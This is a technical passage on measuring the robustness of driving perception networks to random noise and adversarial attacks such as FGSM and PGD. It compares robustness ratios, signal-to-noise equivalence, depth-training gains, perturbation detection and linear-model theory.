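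For a single perturbation, the five measures can produce at most three different rankings. Corruption error ranks networks exactly as the absolute score does, because it divides every network's error by the same reference error. Relative corruption error likewise ranks them exactly as the absolute drop does, as long as the reference network's score drops. The ratio can produce a third ranking.

If the network with the higher clean score loses fewer points under perturbation, it also keeps a larger share of its clean score. If it keeps a larger share, it also has the higher score under perturbation. Neither implication holds in reverse. The absolute score is therefore the most lenient measure for a network that is strong on clean images, the drop is the strictest, and the ratio lies between them. If the stronger network also has the smaller drop, it does better on all three measures, so the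 choice of measure does not change the ranking.

### What the measures reward

The absolute score shows which network is more accurate on the disturbed image. A car's planning software has to use the network's output on that image, however accurate the network is on clean images.

The drop and the ratio are both meant to remove the effect of a network's general quality, but they rest on different assumptions about how much a network would lose if it were better only in general quality. Two networks count as equally robust under the drop if they lose the same number of points, and under the ratio if they lose the same proportion of their clean scores. The results below, from Michaelis and colleagues, include an example of each pattern. The detectors all come from the same family and process the same everyday photographs.

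| Change to the detector | Clean score | Corrupted score | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Stronger image encoder | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Strongest image encoder | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| More elaborate output stage (Cascade) | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Most elaborate output stage (Cascade Mask) | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |

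With better encoders, the drop stayed at about 18 points, so the ratio rose with the clean score. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with encoder capacity, but measured by the drop, it did not change. With better output stages, the ratio stayed at about 50% while the drop grew by two points, so robustness was unchanged when measured by the ratio but fell when measured by the drop. The two detectors with clean scores of 41.3 and 41.2 started nearly equal, so the choice of measure barely affects their comparison. The one with the better encoder scored 2.7 points higher on corrupted images. This supports the conclusion that the encoder matters more, but it doesn't settle whether equal robustness should mean an equal drop or an equal ratio.

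A ratio can also make a weak network look good. In the results from Xie and colleagues, a small version of BEVFormer that uses no earlier video frames has the highest mean resilience rate, 76.9%, but its clean detection score is only 0.262, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sparse4D has a clean score of 0.544 and a resilience rate of 55.0%. Multiplying the clean scores by the rates gives average scores under corruption of 0.202 for the small BEVFormer and 0.299 for Sparse4D. Sparse4D therefore performs much better overall in fog, snow and darkness, despite its lower resilience rate.

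Sparse4D also shows that a high clean score can lower a network's resilience rate. The benchmark's reference network, DETR3D, has a clean score of 0.422 and a resilience rate of 70.8%, which again gives 0.299 under corruption. On average, the two networks perform equally well on corrupted images, and Sparse4D performs better on clean ones. Sparse4D's mean corruption error is therefore 100.01%, a tie with the reference, but its resilience rate is almost 16 points lower. Whether this makes it less robust depends on how robustness is defined. Sparse4D loses more when conditions worsen, which could matter if the rest of the car relies on its good-weather performance. But replacing it with DETR3D would not improve the average result in bad conditions.

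The extreme case is a network that labels every pixel of every image as road. No perturbation can change its output, so its ratio is 100% and its drop is zero. However, these measures do not always favor weak networks. A version of the BEVerse network that does not use earlier frames has the lowest clean score in the benchmark, 0.160, and also the lowest resilience rate, 28.2%.

Measures that use a reference network can also hide differences when errors are close to 100%. In Kamann and Rother's tests, Gaussian noise left the network GSCNN with an mIoU of 5.5% and the reference ICNet with 8.4%, averaged over three noise levels. ICNet's score was about one and a half times as high, yet GSCNN's corruption degradation is 103%, which suggests a near tie. GSCNN started from 80.9% and ICNet from 65.9%, so they kept 7% and 13% of their clean mIoU, and GSCNN's relative corruption degradation is 131%.

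Relative corruption degradation becomes unstable when the reference network's score barely drops. A realistic lens blur lowered ICNet's score by 0.7 points and DilatedNet's by 7.5 points. DilatedNet's relative corruption degradation is therefore above 1,000%, and a change of a few tenths of a point in ICNet's score would alter it by hundreds of percentage points. Kamann and Rother left the blur out of their averages for this reason. A ratio to the network's own clean score avoids the problem unless that score is close to zero.

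### Scores that a network can get without looking

Dividing by the clean score makes sense if a score of zero means that the network has lost all useful ability, but for many tasks a trivial answer scores more than zero. In the 100-pixel image used earlier to explain mIoU, 60 pixels are road. A network that labels all 100 pixels as road gets an IoU of 60% for road and zero for car and person, so its mIoU is 20% even though it has recognised nothing.

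One correction is to subtract the trivial score t from both sides of the ratio:

Q_corrected = (mIoU on perturbed images − t) / (mIoU on clean images − t)

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a task has only two classes, drivable and not drivable, and 70% of the pixels are not drivable. Labelling every pixel "not drivable" gives IoUs of 70% and 0%, so t, their mean, is 35%. Network A then keeps 13 of its 45 points above t, or 28.9%, and network B keeps 7 of 25, or 28.0%. B led by ten percentage points before the correction and is now slightly behind. For these two networks, the order changes once t exceeds about 34%.

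Cityscapes is usually evaluated on 19 classes, so the effect on mIoU is much smaller. If road fills a third of the pixels, labelling every pixel as road gives an mIoU of about 1.8%. This matters only at the bottom of the curve. Under FGSM with ε = 16, the network that Klingner and colleagues trained without depth estimation has a Q of 2.4%, which corresponds to an mIoU of 1.5%. That is no better than labelling every pixel as road, so small differences in Q at this level mean little.

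*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. These models can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question, and corrupting the image does not affect this part of their score. The benchmark therefore measures the loss relative to how much the image contributes to each model's performance. It also reports mean corruption error, which ranks the models differently. Models with high overall accuracy tend to have lower corruption error, while some models with moderate accuracy but a large gain from the image do better on the first measure.

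### What averages hide

Two very different curves can have the same average over strengths. A network with Q values of 95%, 90% and 25% at three strengths has a mean of 70%, and so does one that stays at 70% throughout. The first is the better choice if strong disturbances are rare and the car can detect them and slow down, but the second may be safer if the car can't do this.

The average also depends on which attack strengths the tester includes. Over all seven strengths of the FGSM test from 2020, the network without depth training has a mean Q of 36.8%. Leaving out the three weakest attacks lowers it to 21.4%. Benchmark designers often make such choices. Xie and colleagues picked severity levels that would avoid very large losses, and Kamann and Rother used only the first three of five levels for noise because the damage was so great.

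Averages over severity levels also mix unequal noise strengths. Kamann and Rother list the signal-to-noise ratios of their noise levels on Cityscapes. The ratio is 13.2 for the mildest Gaussian noise and 14.4 for level 3 of their own camera-noise model, so all three levels of camera noise in their average were weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise. Their best DeepLabv3+ version kept an mIoU of 50.2% under camera noise and 14.9% under Gaussian noise, but unequal strength could explain much of this gap.

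An average over types of perturbation depends on how much weight each type gets. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that estimates of robustness vary a lot with the choice of corruptions, and that some corruptions overlap, meaning that networks which resist one tend to resist the other. Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are forms of noise, so an average over all 15 may count an improvement against noise three times. Dividing a network's error on each corruption by a reference network's error also changes the weights. If the reference has an error of 30% under a change in brightness and 90% under noise, an improvement of three percentage points lowers the resulting corruption error by 10 percentage points for brightness but only 3.3 for noise.

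A single mean can also hide opposite results. In the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, the full version of BEVerse with its smaller image encoder has a mean corruption error of 110.7%, somewhat worse than the reference. It is better than the reference when camera frames go missing (94.2%) and far worse in the dark (130.4%). Mixing noise with attacks makes an overall mean even harder to interpret. *RESBev* (2026), which proposes a method for making such networks more robust, tests seven natural corruptions and three attacks, including FGSM, at three severity levels. A simple mean over all ten would give attacks 30% of the weight, regardless of how often cars are actually attacked.

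### Reporting the ratio with the clean score

Recent papers use different measures. The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists absolute detection scores, mean corruption error and mean resilience rate side by side. *RECAP* (2026), which tests a new type of classifier on corrupted handwritten digits, uses relative corruption error. By that measure, ResNet-18 stays close to the AlexNet level despite its strong clean accuracy. The search-and-rescue benchmark AegisBench reports the share of people found, while CrowdCC reports the percentage rise in counting error. A percentage rise in error penalises strong networks even more than the drop does. In the example above, A's error grows by 160%, from 20% to 52%, and B's by 45%, from 40% to 58%.

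Reporting Q with the clean score avoids having to choose one measure. Multiplying the two gives the absolute score, and subtracting that from the clean score gives the drop. If the reference network's scores are public, readers can also calculate the other two measures. They can't calculate any of these from Q alone. Michaelis and colleagues require every submission to their benchmark to include the clean score, the corrupted score and the ratio. They rank by the corrupted score and use the other two to distinguish general improvement from better resistance to corruption.

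The 2020 paper reports both numbers for its main comparison on Cityscapes. The network trained only for segmentation has a clean mIoU of 63.5%, and the one that also learned depth has 67.4%. Under FGSM with ε = 8, their Q values are 9.6% and 31.9%, so their absolute scores are 6.1% and 21.5% and their drops are 57.4 and 45.9 points. The network with depth training does better on every measure at this and the other six strengths of the attack, so the improvement does not depend on using a ratio.

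Clean scores are also needed to compare curves across datasets. Klingner and colleagues trained segmentation only on Cityscapes, and without depth training the network's mIoU on clean KITTI images is just 43.0%. For this network, a Q of 50% means an mIoU of 31.8% on Cityscapes but 21.5% on KITTI. Both curves start at 100%, although the network's clean score is about a third lower on KITTI than on Cityscapes.

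## What does the common scale show about noise and attacks?

At the same signal-to-noise ratio, adversarial attacks have reduced the performance of driving perception networks far more than random noise has. The size of the gap depends on the strength of the perturbation, the network and the attack. Klingner and colleagues devised the scale in 2020 for the experiment that provides the most detailed numbers.

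### Two versions of one network

The network in that experiment has an encoder, which condenses an image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a class for every pixel. The encoder is a ResNet18, a small standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs. Klingner and colleagues trained one version for segmentation alone, on the 2,975 labelled training images of Cityscapes. In the other version, the joint network, the encoder also feeds a second decoder that estimates how far each pixel is from the camera.

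The joint network learned depth from 28,937 frames of KITTI video. For each frame, the depth decoder predicts a map of distances, and a helper network predicts how the camera moved between that frame and its neighbours. Software can use these predictions to calculate where each point in the frame appears in a neighbouring frame, then rebuild the frame from the neighbour's colours. Wrong distances produce a bad copy, so the difference between the copy and the real frame can serve as the training loss. This is called self-supervised depth estimation because the video itself provides the frames against which the copies are checked.

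During training, both decoders send a gradient back to the encoder, and a weight λ sets their shares:

g = (1 − λ) · g_depth + λ · g_seg

The choice of λ hardly affected clean scores on Cityscapes but greatly affected them on KITTI. Networks with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 scored 67.4% and 67.7% on Cityscapes, but 49.6% and 29.8% on KITTI. The paper's headline gains over the segmentation-only network, 5.4 points on Cityscapes and 6.6 on KITTI, come from different networks, with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 respectively. Klingner and colleagues used the λ = 0.1 network for their main robustness tests.

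Both versions were tested without the depth decoder, so they did the same amount of computation on each image. Training included random flips and changes in brightness and colour, but no added noise or attacks. Any difference in robustness is therefore a side effect of learning depth from extra video.

### Equal strength, unequal damage

The table gives the mIoU ratio Q of the joint network on Cityscapes.

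| Strength ε | Q under Gaussian noise | Q under FGSM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 73.6% | 26.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 67.8% | 31.9 |
| 1 | 99.4% | 63.5% | 35.9 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 59.9% | 37.1 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 52.2% | 35.3 |
| 8 | 61.4% | 31.9% | 29.5 |
| 16 | 28.0% | 14.5% | 13.5 |

Gaussian noise has almost no effect up to ε = 2, but Q then falls from 97.0% to 28.0% as ε rises to 16. FGSM removes more than a quarter of the clean mIoU even at its weakest setting, ε = 0.25. Raising ε to 2 causes a further drop of only 13.7 points, and the steep decline begins beyond ε = 4.

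How much more damage attacks do than noise depends on ε, so a single ratio would be misleading. At ε = 1, FGSM lowers the network's mIoU by 36.5% from its clean value and noise lowers it by 0.6%, a ratio of about 60. At ε = 16, the losses are 85.5% and 72.0%, a ratio of 1.2. The small difference at ε = 16 does not mean that strong noise is generally almost as effective as an attack, because Q cannot fall below zero and any two perturbations that destroy most of the output will have similar Q values.

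Klingner and colleagues found the direction of the gap unsurprising, since an attacker optimises the perturbation to fool the network.

### Strength at equal damage

In the same table, FGSM at ε = 1 and Gaussian noise at ε = 8 do roughly equal damage, leaving the joint network with a Q of 63.5% and 61.4% respectively. Noise therefore needs about eight times the amplitude, or 64 times the power (18 dB), to do roughly the same harm.

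Interpolation gives a closer match. If Q falls in a straight line between neighbouring entries when ε is on a logarithmic scale, the noise strength that produces a given value q is

ε_noise = ε₁ · 2^((Q₁ − q) / (Q₁ − Q₂))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the noise results just above and below q, at strengths ε₁ and 2ε₁. For FGSM at ε = 1, this gives 4 · 2^(24.0/26.1), or 7.6, and the gap is 20 · log10(7.6/1), or 17.6 dB. The next table repeats the calculation for the other strengths.

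| FGSM strength | Q | Gaussian strength with the same Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73.6% | 5.8 | 27.3 dB |
| 0.5 | 67.8% | 6.7 | 22.6 dB |
| 1 | 63.5% | 7.6 | 17.6 dB |
| 2 | 59.9% | 8.3 | 12.3 dB |
| 4 | 52.2% | 9.7 | 7.7 dB |
| 8 | 31.9% | 14.8 | 5.3 dB |

FGSM at ε = 16 has no entry because none of the tested noise strengths did as much damage. Up to ε = 4, each doubling of the attack's strength narrows the gap by about 5 dB, because the matching noise strength rises only from 5.8 to 9.7 while the attack becomes 16 times stronger. So no single factor converts noise results into attack results, even for one network and one attack.

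The gaps in the last column are less precise than their decimals suggest. Matching from Gaussian noise at ε = 8 instead of FGSM at ε = 1 gives an FGSM strength of 1.5 and a gap of 14.5 dB. The two starting points differ by only 2.1 points of Q, but the FGSM curve is so flat there that a small change in Q corresponds to a large change in strength. Retraining the network from a different random start could easily shift Q by that much. The 27 dB gap in the first row also holds only if the attacker can use fractions of a grey level, because rounding to 8 bits would erase the attack.

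### What depth training adds

Klingner and colleagues found that the joint network kept a larger share of its clean mIoU than the segmentation-only network under both kinds of noise and both attacks. Under noise, the advantage became clear from ε = 2, because neither network lost much when the noise was weaker. Under FGSM at ε = 1, 2 and 4, Q was 63.5%, 59.9% and 52.2% for the joint network and 51.0%, 43.9% and 29.6% for the segmentation-only network.

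The segmentation-only network falls to 51.0% at ε = 1, and by the same interpolation the joint network reaches that value at about ε = 4.2. An attacker would therefore need about four times the amplitude, or 12 dB more power, to do the same damage to the joint network. For starting strengths from ε = 0.25 to 4, this advantage varies between 7 and 14 dB. This is a large improvement for a method that adds no computation at test time, but even with depth training, FGSM at ε = 1 does as much damage as noise about 18 dB stronger.

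Klingner and Fingscheidt followed up these results in a chapter of *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022). They replaced the fixed weight λ with GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training so that both tasks progress at a similar rate. With depth training on KITTI, Q under Gaussian noise at ε = 16 rose from 18.4% for the segmentation-only network to between 27.5% and 33.3%, depending on the GradNorm setting. Under FGSM at ε = 8, it rose from 9.6% to 33.4% in the best case.

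The 2020 paper left open whether these gains came from the depth task or from the extra images. To find out, Klingner and Fingscheidt also trained networks that learned depth from Cityscapes video, so both tasks used the same dataset. Under FGSM at ε = 8, the best of these networks reached only 21.8%, a gain about half as large as the one from KITTI video. Under Gaussian noise, they did better than the segmentation-only network up to ε = 4, but about the same or worse at higher strengths.

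Klingner and Fingscheidt take this to indicate that data from another domain, more than the additional task, made the networks more robust. The evidence is good for strong noise, where the depth task brought no benefit without the KITTI images. It is weaker for FGSM, since depth training on Cityscapes alone more than doubled Q. Even that gain might not come from the task, because the Cityscapes video was also new data, with 30 frames for each labelled image, or about 89,000 in all. This is three times as many as KITTI has, so the number of frames cannot explain KITTI's advantage. A more likely reason is that its images come from a different camera and different streets.

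A 2020 result also suggests that the data explanation is right. With λ = 1, the depth decoder sends no gradient to the encoder, so the encoder learns nothing from the depth task. Klingner and colleagues nevertheless found that this network did better on clean images than the segmentation-only one. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over the images in the current training batch. The KITTI frames changed those averages. Because this result covers only clean images, a more direct way to separate the two explanations would be to train a network with KITTI frames in every batch but no depth loss, then test it with noise and FGSM.

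The networks trained on Cityscapes video also show that robustness to noise and to attacks can change independently. At ε = 8, they did clearly better than the segmentation-only network under FGSM, but no better under Gaussian noise of the same power. A noise test alone would have missed the benefit of the training at this strength, and an FGSM test alone would have made the improvement look general.

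### A newer network and a second dataset

The most recent results on this scale come from Görnhardt and colleagues, who tested a small version of SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network. Their version represents each class by a code instead of a single output, and they use these codes to detect perturbations. They trained a separate network for each dataset, and mIoU on unperturbed images is about 76.5% for Cityscapes and 57.6% for BDD100K. They tested perturbation strengths from 1 to 16.

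| Perturbation | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Most harmful up to ε = 2 | Most harmful up to ε = 4 |
| PGD | Most harmful from ε = 4 | Most harmful from ε = 8 |
| Gaussian noise | Little effect up to ε = 2 | Negligible up to ε = 4, minor from ε = 8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Little effect up to ε = 4 | Negligible up to ε = 4, minor from ε = 8 |

The pattern from 2020 therefore also holds for a different type of network. Noise does noticeable harm only above a threshold, while gradient attacks do serious damage even below it. On Cityscapes, the threshold for Gaussian noise is also about the same as in 2020, since the joint network from that year still had a Q of 97.0% at ε = 2.

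On BDD100K, noise did only minor harm even at ε = 8 and 16, although the dataset contains many dark images, for which the same ε means a lower signal-to-noise ratio. One possible reason is that the network learned to cope with noise during training, since night recordings already contain sensor noise. The tests do not isolate this effect, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

The lowest Q on Cityscapes was 2.7%, under PGD. This corresponds to an mIoU of about 2%, which is hardly better than labelling every pixel as road. Under the attack that relabels cars, the lowest Q was 70.1%. This attack tries to replace each car label with the class of the nearest other object or surface and leave the other labels unchanged. Görnhardt and colleagues call it the Metzen attack because Metzen et al. introduced it in a 2017 paper.

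The mIoU ratio is a poor measure of success for such an attack. Car is one of 19 classes, so losing it entirely lowers the mIoU by at most 100/19, or 5.3 points. An attack that erased every car and changed nothing else would leave an mIoU of at least 71.2% and a Q of at least 93%. By this measure, it would look less harmful than Gaussian noise at ε = 4 did for the joint network in 2020, even though failing to detect other cars is obviously dangerous when driving.

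The same calculation shows that the attack also did a lot of damage to other classes. A Q of 70.1% corresponds to an mIoU of about 53.6%, which is 23 points below the clean score, and at most 5.3 points of that loss can come from the car class. Some of the rest probably comes from the relabelling itself, because every car pixel relabelled as bicycle or truck counts as a false positive for that class, and the pixels of a few parked cars can outnumber all the correct pixels of a rare class. The perturbation may also have disturbed parts of the image that the attack was meant to leave alone.

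Görnhardt and colleagues ran similar tests on object detection, using average precision instead of mIoU in the ratio. They compared four attacks on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. One raises the detector's overall error, one makes objects vanish, one fabricates objects, and one gives objects the wrong class. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, all four had similar effects, and the ratio was close to zero from ε = 4. Noise did no harm up to ε = 2. On BDD100K, the attacks did more damage as their strength rose, with fabrication slightly less effective than the others. Noise had no effect up to ε = 4 and only a slight one after that.

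At equal power, Gaussian noise did more harm than salt-and-pepper noise to segmentation on Cityscapes, but less to object detection on Pascal VOC. So even for random noise, power alone does not determine which kind does more harm.

### Detecting perturbations of equal strength

Görnhardt and colleagues detect perturbations by giving each class a codeword of zeros and ones whose length is a power of two. Nineteen classes need at least 32 bits, and any two of these 32-bit codewords differ in exactly 16 bits. The network predicts each bit separately, as a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is split between two classes, the bits should form a blend of the two codewords. Under a perturbation, the bits often fit no valid blend. For each pixel, the method finds the nearest valid blend and measures how far the predicted bits are from it.

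Unclear parts of a clean image also produce large errors, so a detector that relied only on the size of the error would raise false alarms. In the variant that worked best on Cityscapes, a small additional network, trained on clean images, predicts the error value that 85% of pixels at a given confidence level stay below. The detector counts the pixels whose error exceeds that value.

The table gives the results on Cityscapes as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AuROC). The AuROC is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

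| Perturbation | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.9% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 96.4% |
| PGD | 90.6% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| Metzen attack | 61.3% | 69.6% | 80.1% | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 54.7% | 61.4% | 74.8% | 91.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50.2% | 50.9% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 89.1% |

At ε = 4, the detector scores 99.9% at separating PGD images from clean ones, but only 61.4% for images with Gaussian noise. It responds to inconsistencies in the network's output rather than the size of the change in the image. It therefore has trouble detecting noise that leaves the output intact, but missing such noise does little harm.

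However, the damage an attack does is only loosely related to how easily it is detected. At ε = 16, the AuROC is 91.9% for both PGD and the Metzen attack, although PGD leaves the network with 2.7% of its clean mIoU and the Metzen attack leaves it with 70.1%. PGD also becomes harder to detect beyond ε = 4, even as it does more damage. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the paper's own figures for FGSM differ by about that much. Its pooled AuROC over all five strengths is 95.9%, but the five values in the table average 93.7%, and the two figures should agree if every strength contributes the same number of images.

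Görnhardt and colleagues give detailed BDD100K results for a simpler variant that uses only the average size of the error. At ε = 4, its AuROC was 86.6% for FGSM, 85.9% for PGD, 59.4% for Gaussian noise and 53.0% for salt-and-pepper noise. At ε = 16, its AuROC reached 96.9% for PGD but only 67.8% for Gaussian noise, which is consistent with the minor damage noise did on this dataset.

A working system needs a fixed threshold. If the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean images, the Cityscapes detector catches 82.5% of the PGD images across all strengths, 32.9% of those with Gaussian noise and 31.9% of those under the Metzen attack. The detector misses noise and Metzen images at almost the same rate, but many of the missed noise images are harmless, whereas the missed Metzen images may be ones in which cars have disappeared from the output.

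In object detection, the method could barely detect some damaging perturbations. On Pascal VOC, both kinds of noise reduced average precision from ε = 4, yet the method's best variant had an AuROC over all strengths of only 50.2% for Gaussian noise and 51.2% for salt-and-pepper noise. For the attack that makes objects vanish, the AuROC was 70.6%, but at a 5% false alarm rate the method caught only 1.7% of the attacked images, fewer than the 5% that random alarms would have caught. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that the network confidently classifies the vanished objects as background, which weakens a method that looks for inconsistencies in detected objects.

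### Weak attacks understate the gap

Because FGSM can miss the most harmful perturbation, the gaps of 5 to 27 dB calculated above are closer to minimum values. A better attack would do the same damage with less power, while the noise strength needed to match that damage would stay the same.

FGSM probably falls furthest short at high strengths, where its straight-line approximation is least accurate. Part of the narrowing from 27 to 5 dB may therefore reflect FGSM's weakness rather than a growing effect of noise. The SegFormer results are consistent with this, since PGD overtook FGSM at the higher strengths on both datasets.

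The reason PGD did less damage than FGSM at low strengths is less clear. It may be partly PGD's shortfall in power, which is up to about 4 dB at the settings Görnhardt and colleagues used. The step size grows with ε, so the shortfall may be similar at every strength. If so, correcting it would shift the whole PGD curve towards lower strengths, and PGD would overtake FGSM earlier.

Another possible reason is that both attacks are designed to raise the loss, while the test measures mIoU. The loss adds up the errors at all pixels and keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in a wrong class. The mIoU depends only on which class scores highest at each pixel, so more confidence in a wrong class does not lower it further. PGD could therefore reach a higher loss than FGSM and still leave more pixels correct.

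On Cityscapes, running only PGD would have underestimated the possible damage at ε = 1 and 2, and running only FGSM would have underestimated it at ε = 4 and above. A simple remedy is to run several attacks and report the lowest Q at each strength. Choosing the most harmful attack for each image would usually give an even lower Q.

*Trying Harder Pays Off* (2024) found that segmentation networks considered robust were vulnerable to stronger attacks. Depth training raised Q from 9.6% to 33.4%, but that result is for FGSM alone. It could mean that few small perturbations can fool the joint network, or only that one gradient step no longer finds the ones that can.

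Klingner and colleagues raise a similar concern about other defences, many of which work by making the gradient hard to use. Attackers can get around such defences, for example by approximating the gradient or computing the attack on a different network. Depth training is not designed to hide the gradient, and the joint network also did better under PGD, which is evidence that the improvement is real. But the 2020 paper does not give the number or size of the PGD steps, so it is hard to judge how thorough the attack was.

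A tester could easily check the reported gain by computing perturbations on the segmentation-only network and applying them to the joint network at the same ε. If these did more harm than perturbations computed on the joint network itself, the joint network's gradients would be a poor guide to its weaknesses, and the reported gain would be overstated. If they did less harm, that would rule out one common error, but it would not prove that the network is robust. The tester could also run PGD with more steps until Q stops falling.

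A stronger attack also takes more computation. FGSM needs one gradient per image, the PGD attack on SegFormer needs ten, and the Metzen attack needs sixty. Klingner and Fingscheidt note that attacks computed for a single image may pose little danger in practice because they require this computation. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing a universal perturbation in advance, which is one fixed pattern that fools a network on many images. Its ε is calculated in the same way as for any other perturbation, so a tester could plot it next to FGSM and Gaussian noise. The curve would show how much of the gap between noise and attacks remains when an attacker cannot adapt the perturbation to each frame.

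## Why does an attack do more damage than noise of the same power?

An attacker picks the sign of every change so that all the changes push the network's output in the same direction. In random noise the signs are random, and most of the changes cancel out. A linear score, which is a weighted sum of the image values plus a constant, shows how large the difference can get:

s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

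Suppose a classifier answers "car" whenever s is positive.

### A linear score

A perturbation r changes the score by w · r. To lower the score, FGSM sets r_j to −ε where the weight w_j is positive and to +ε where it is negative. Each value then lowers the score by ε|w_j|, and the total drop is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values:

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

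Gaussian noise with σ = ε has the same power. Each term w_j r_j now has mean zero and variance ε²w_j². The variances of independent terms add up, so the score changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation

ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

With the four weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, FGSM lowers the score by 4ε, and the noise typically moves it by 2ε. With a million weights of this size, FGSM lowers the score by 1,000,000ε, and the noise typically moves it by 1,000ε. FGSM's effect grows in proportion to the number of weights, d, because its changes all push the score in the same direction, while the typical effect of random changes grows only with √d.

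The ratio of the two effects is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ, their average absolute value is τ√(2/π), or about 0.8τ, so ‖w‖₁ is close to dτ√(2/π). Their average square is τ², so ‖w‖₂ is close to τ√d. Dividing gives

‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ ≈ √(2d/π)

A colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels has d = 1,572,864 values. If w points in a random direction, the ratio is about 1,001, or 60 dB. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that this estimate becomes more accurate as d grows. For other weights, the ratio ranges from 1, when only one value matters, to √d (about 1,254), when all weights have the same size.

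At a given signal-to-noise ratio, the most harmful perturbation is an attack constrained only in its L2 norm. For a linear score, this perturbation is proportional to w and, at the same power as FGSM, lowers the score by ε√d‖w‖₂. FGSM with Gaussian weights achieves 80% of that reduction because it cannot change any value by more than ε, which makes it 2 dB weaker.

How much stronger noise must be to match FGSM depends on how often the noise has to change the network's answer. If FGSM only just brings an image's score down to zero, noise with the same ε would need a draw 1,001 standard deviations from the mean to do the same, which will never happen. Noise with 430 times the amplitude changes the answer in 1% of draws, and noise with 1,001 times the amplitude changes it in 16%.

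### From a thousand to eight

On a real segmentation network, Gaussian noise needed only about eight times the amplitude of FGSM at ε = 1 to do roughly the same damage. The theoretical papers discussed below test classifiers that give the whole image one label, so they do not explain why the factor is much smaller here. The explanations that follow are conjectures, but simple calculations show how much some of them could contribute.

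One possible explanation is that the weights are concentrated on a small part of the image. If a pixel's label depends on only k image values, the ratio falls to √(2k/π). For a surrounding square of 100 by 100 pixels, k is 30,000 and the ratio is 138. For the ratio to fall to eight, the label would have to depend on about 100 values, or 34 pixels. That seems too few for a network that has to tell a bus from a building, so concentration probably explains only part of the difference. Correlation between neighbouring weights does not change the ratio by itself, because the ratio depends only on the sizes of the weights.

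A segmentation network also makes more than half a million decisions at once, and a single perturbation has to serve them all. Raising one image value may push one pixel towards the wrong class and another towards the right one. Suppose n decisions depend on the same d values through independent Gaussian weights. The attacker's best compromise is to follow the sign of the summed weights, which shifts each decision by only 1/√n as much as an attack on that decision alone. The ratio becomes

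√( 2d / (πn) )

An image has three values per pixel, so if every pixel is an independent decision, d/n is 3 and the ratio is only 1.4. If all pixels shared the same weights, the ratio would still be 1,001. Real networks must lie in between, since neighbouring pixels on the same car depend on much the same evidence. A ratio of eight corresponds to independent groups of about 34 pixels. This is a toy model, but it shows that the number of decisions could account for the whole difference. It also makes the testable prediction that, at equal power, the gap between noise and an attack should be much larger when the attacker targets a single pedestrian than when the target is the whole image.

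Non-linearity can affect both sides of the comparison. FGSM uses the slope at the clean image, and the slope changes further away. In a linear model, eight times the strength gives eight times the shift, but the FGSM curve that Klingner and colleagues measured was fairly flat between ε = 0.25 and ε = 2. (A wide spread in how confident the network is about different pixels could also flatten the curve.) Noise, meanwhile, can do more than scatter the score. If the score curves, noise also shifts its average by approximately

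(σ²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives of s over all image values)

This shift grows with the square of the noise amplitude, so it could be negligible in weak noise and large in strong noise. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) identifies such a systematic bias as a major cause of errors under random perturbations. The paper studies language models, so its result is at most an analogy for camera networks.

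Comparing two kinds of noise gives better evidence of non-linearity. If every value changes independently, a linear score responds almost identically to Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise of the same power, because only the variance matters. But in tests by Görnhardt and colleagues, one type was more harmful for segmentation and the other for object detection. Salt-and-pepper noise that turns whole pixels black or white changes three colour values together. This might explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain why the order reverses.

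Finally, FGSM's failure to find the most harmful perturbations also holds the measured factor down, by an unknown amount.

A tester could separate these explanations with fairly little computation by calculating ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ for the gradient g of a single pixel's score in a real network. A value in the hundreds would rule out concentrated weights as the main cause. The tester could then measure how much FGSM and noise each change that score, to check whether the network responds as the linear model predicts. Repeating the test with more and more pixels would show how much the attack weakens when one perturbation has to change all their scores.

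### What theory establishes

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already separated robustness to random noise from robustness to attacks for linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to non-linear ones. They let r* be the smallest perturbation, in L2 norm, that changes the label. They then restrict the perturbation to a random subspace with m dimensions and look for the smallest one there, r_S. With high probability,

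‖r_S‖₂ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂

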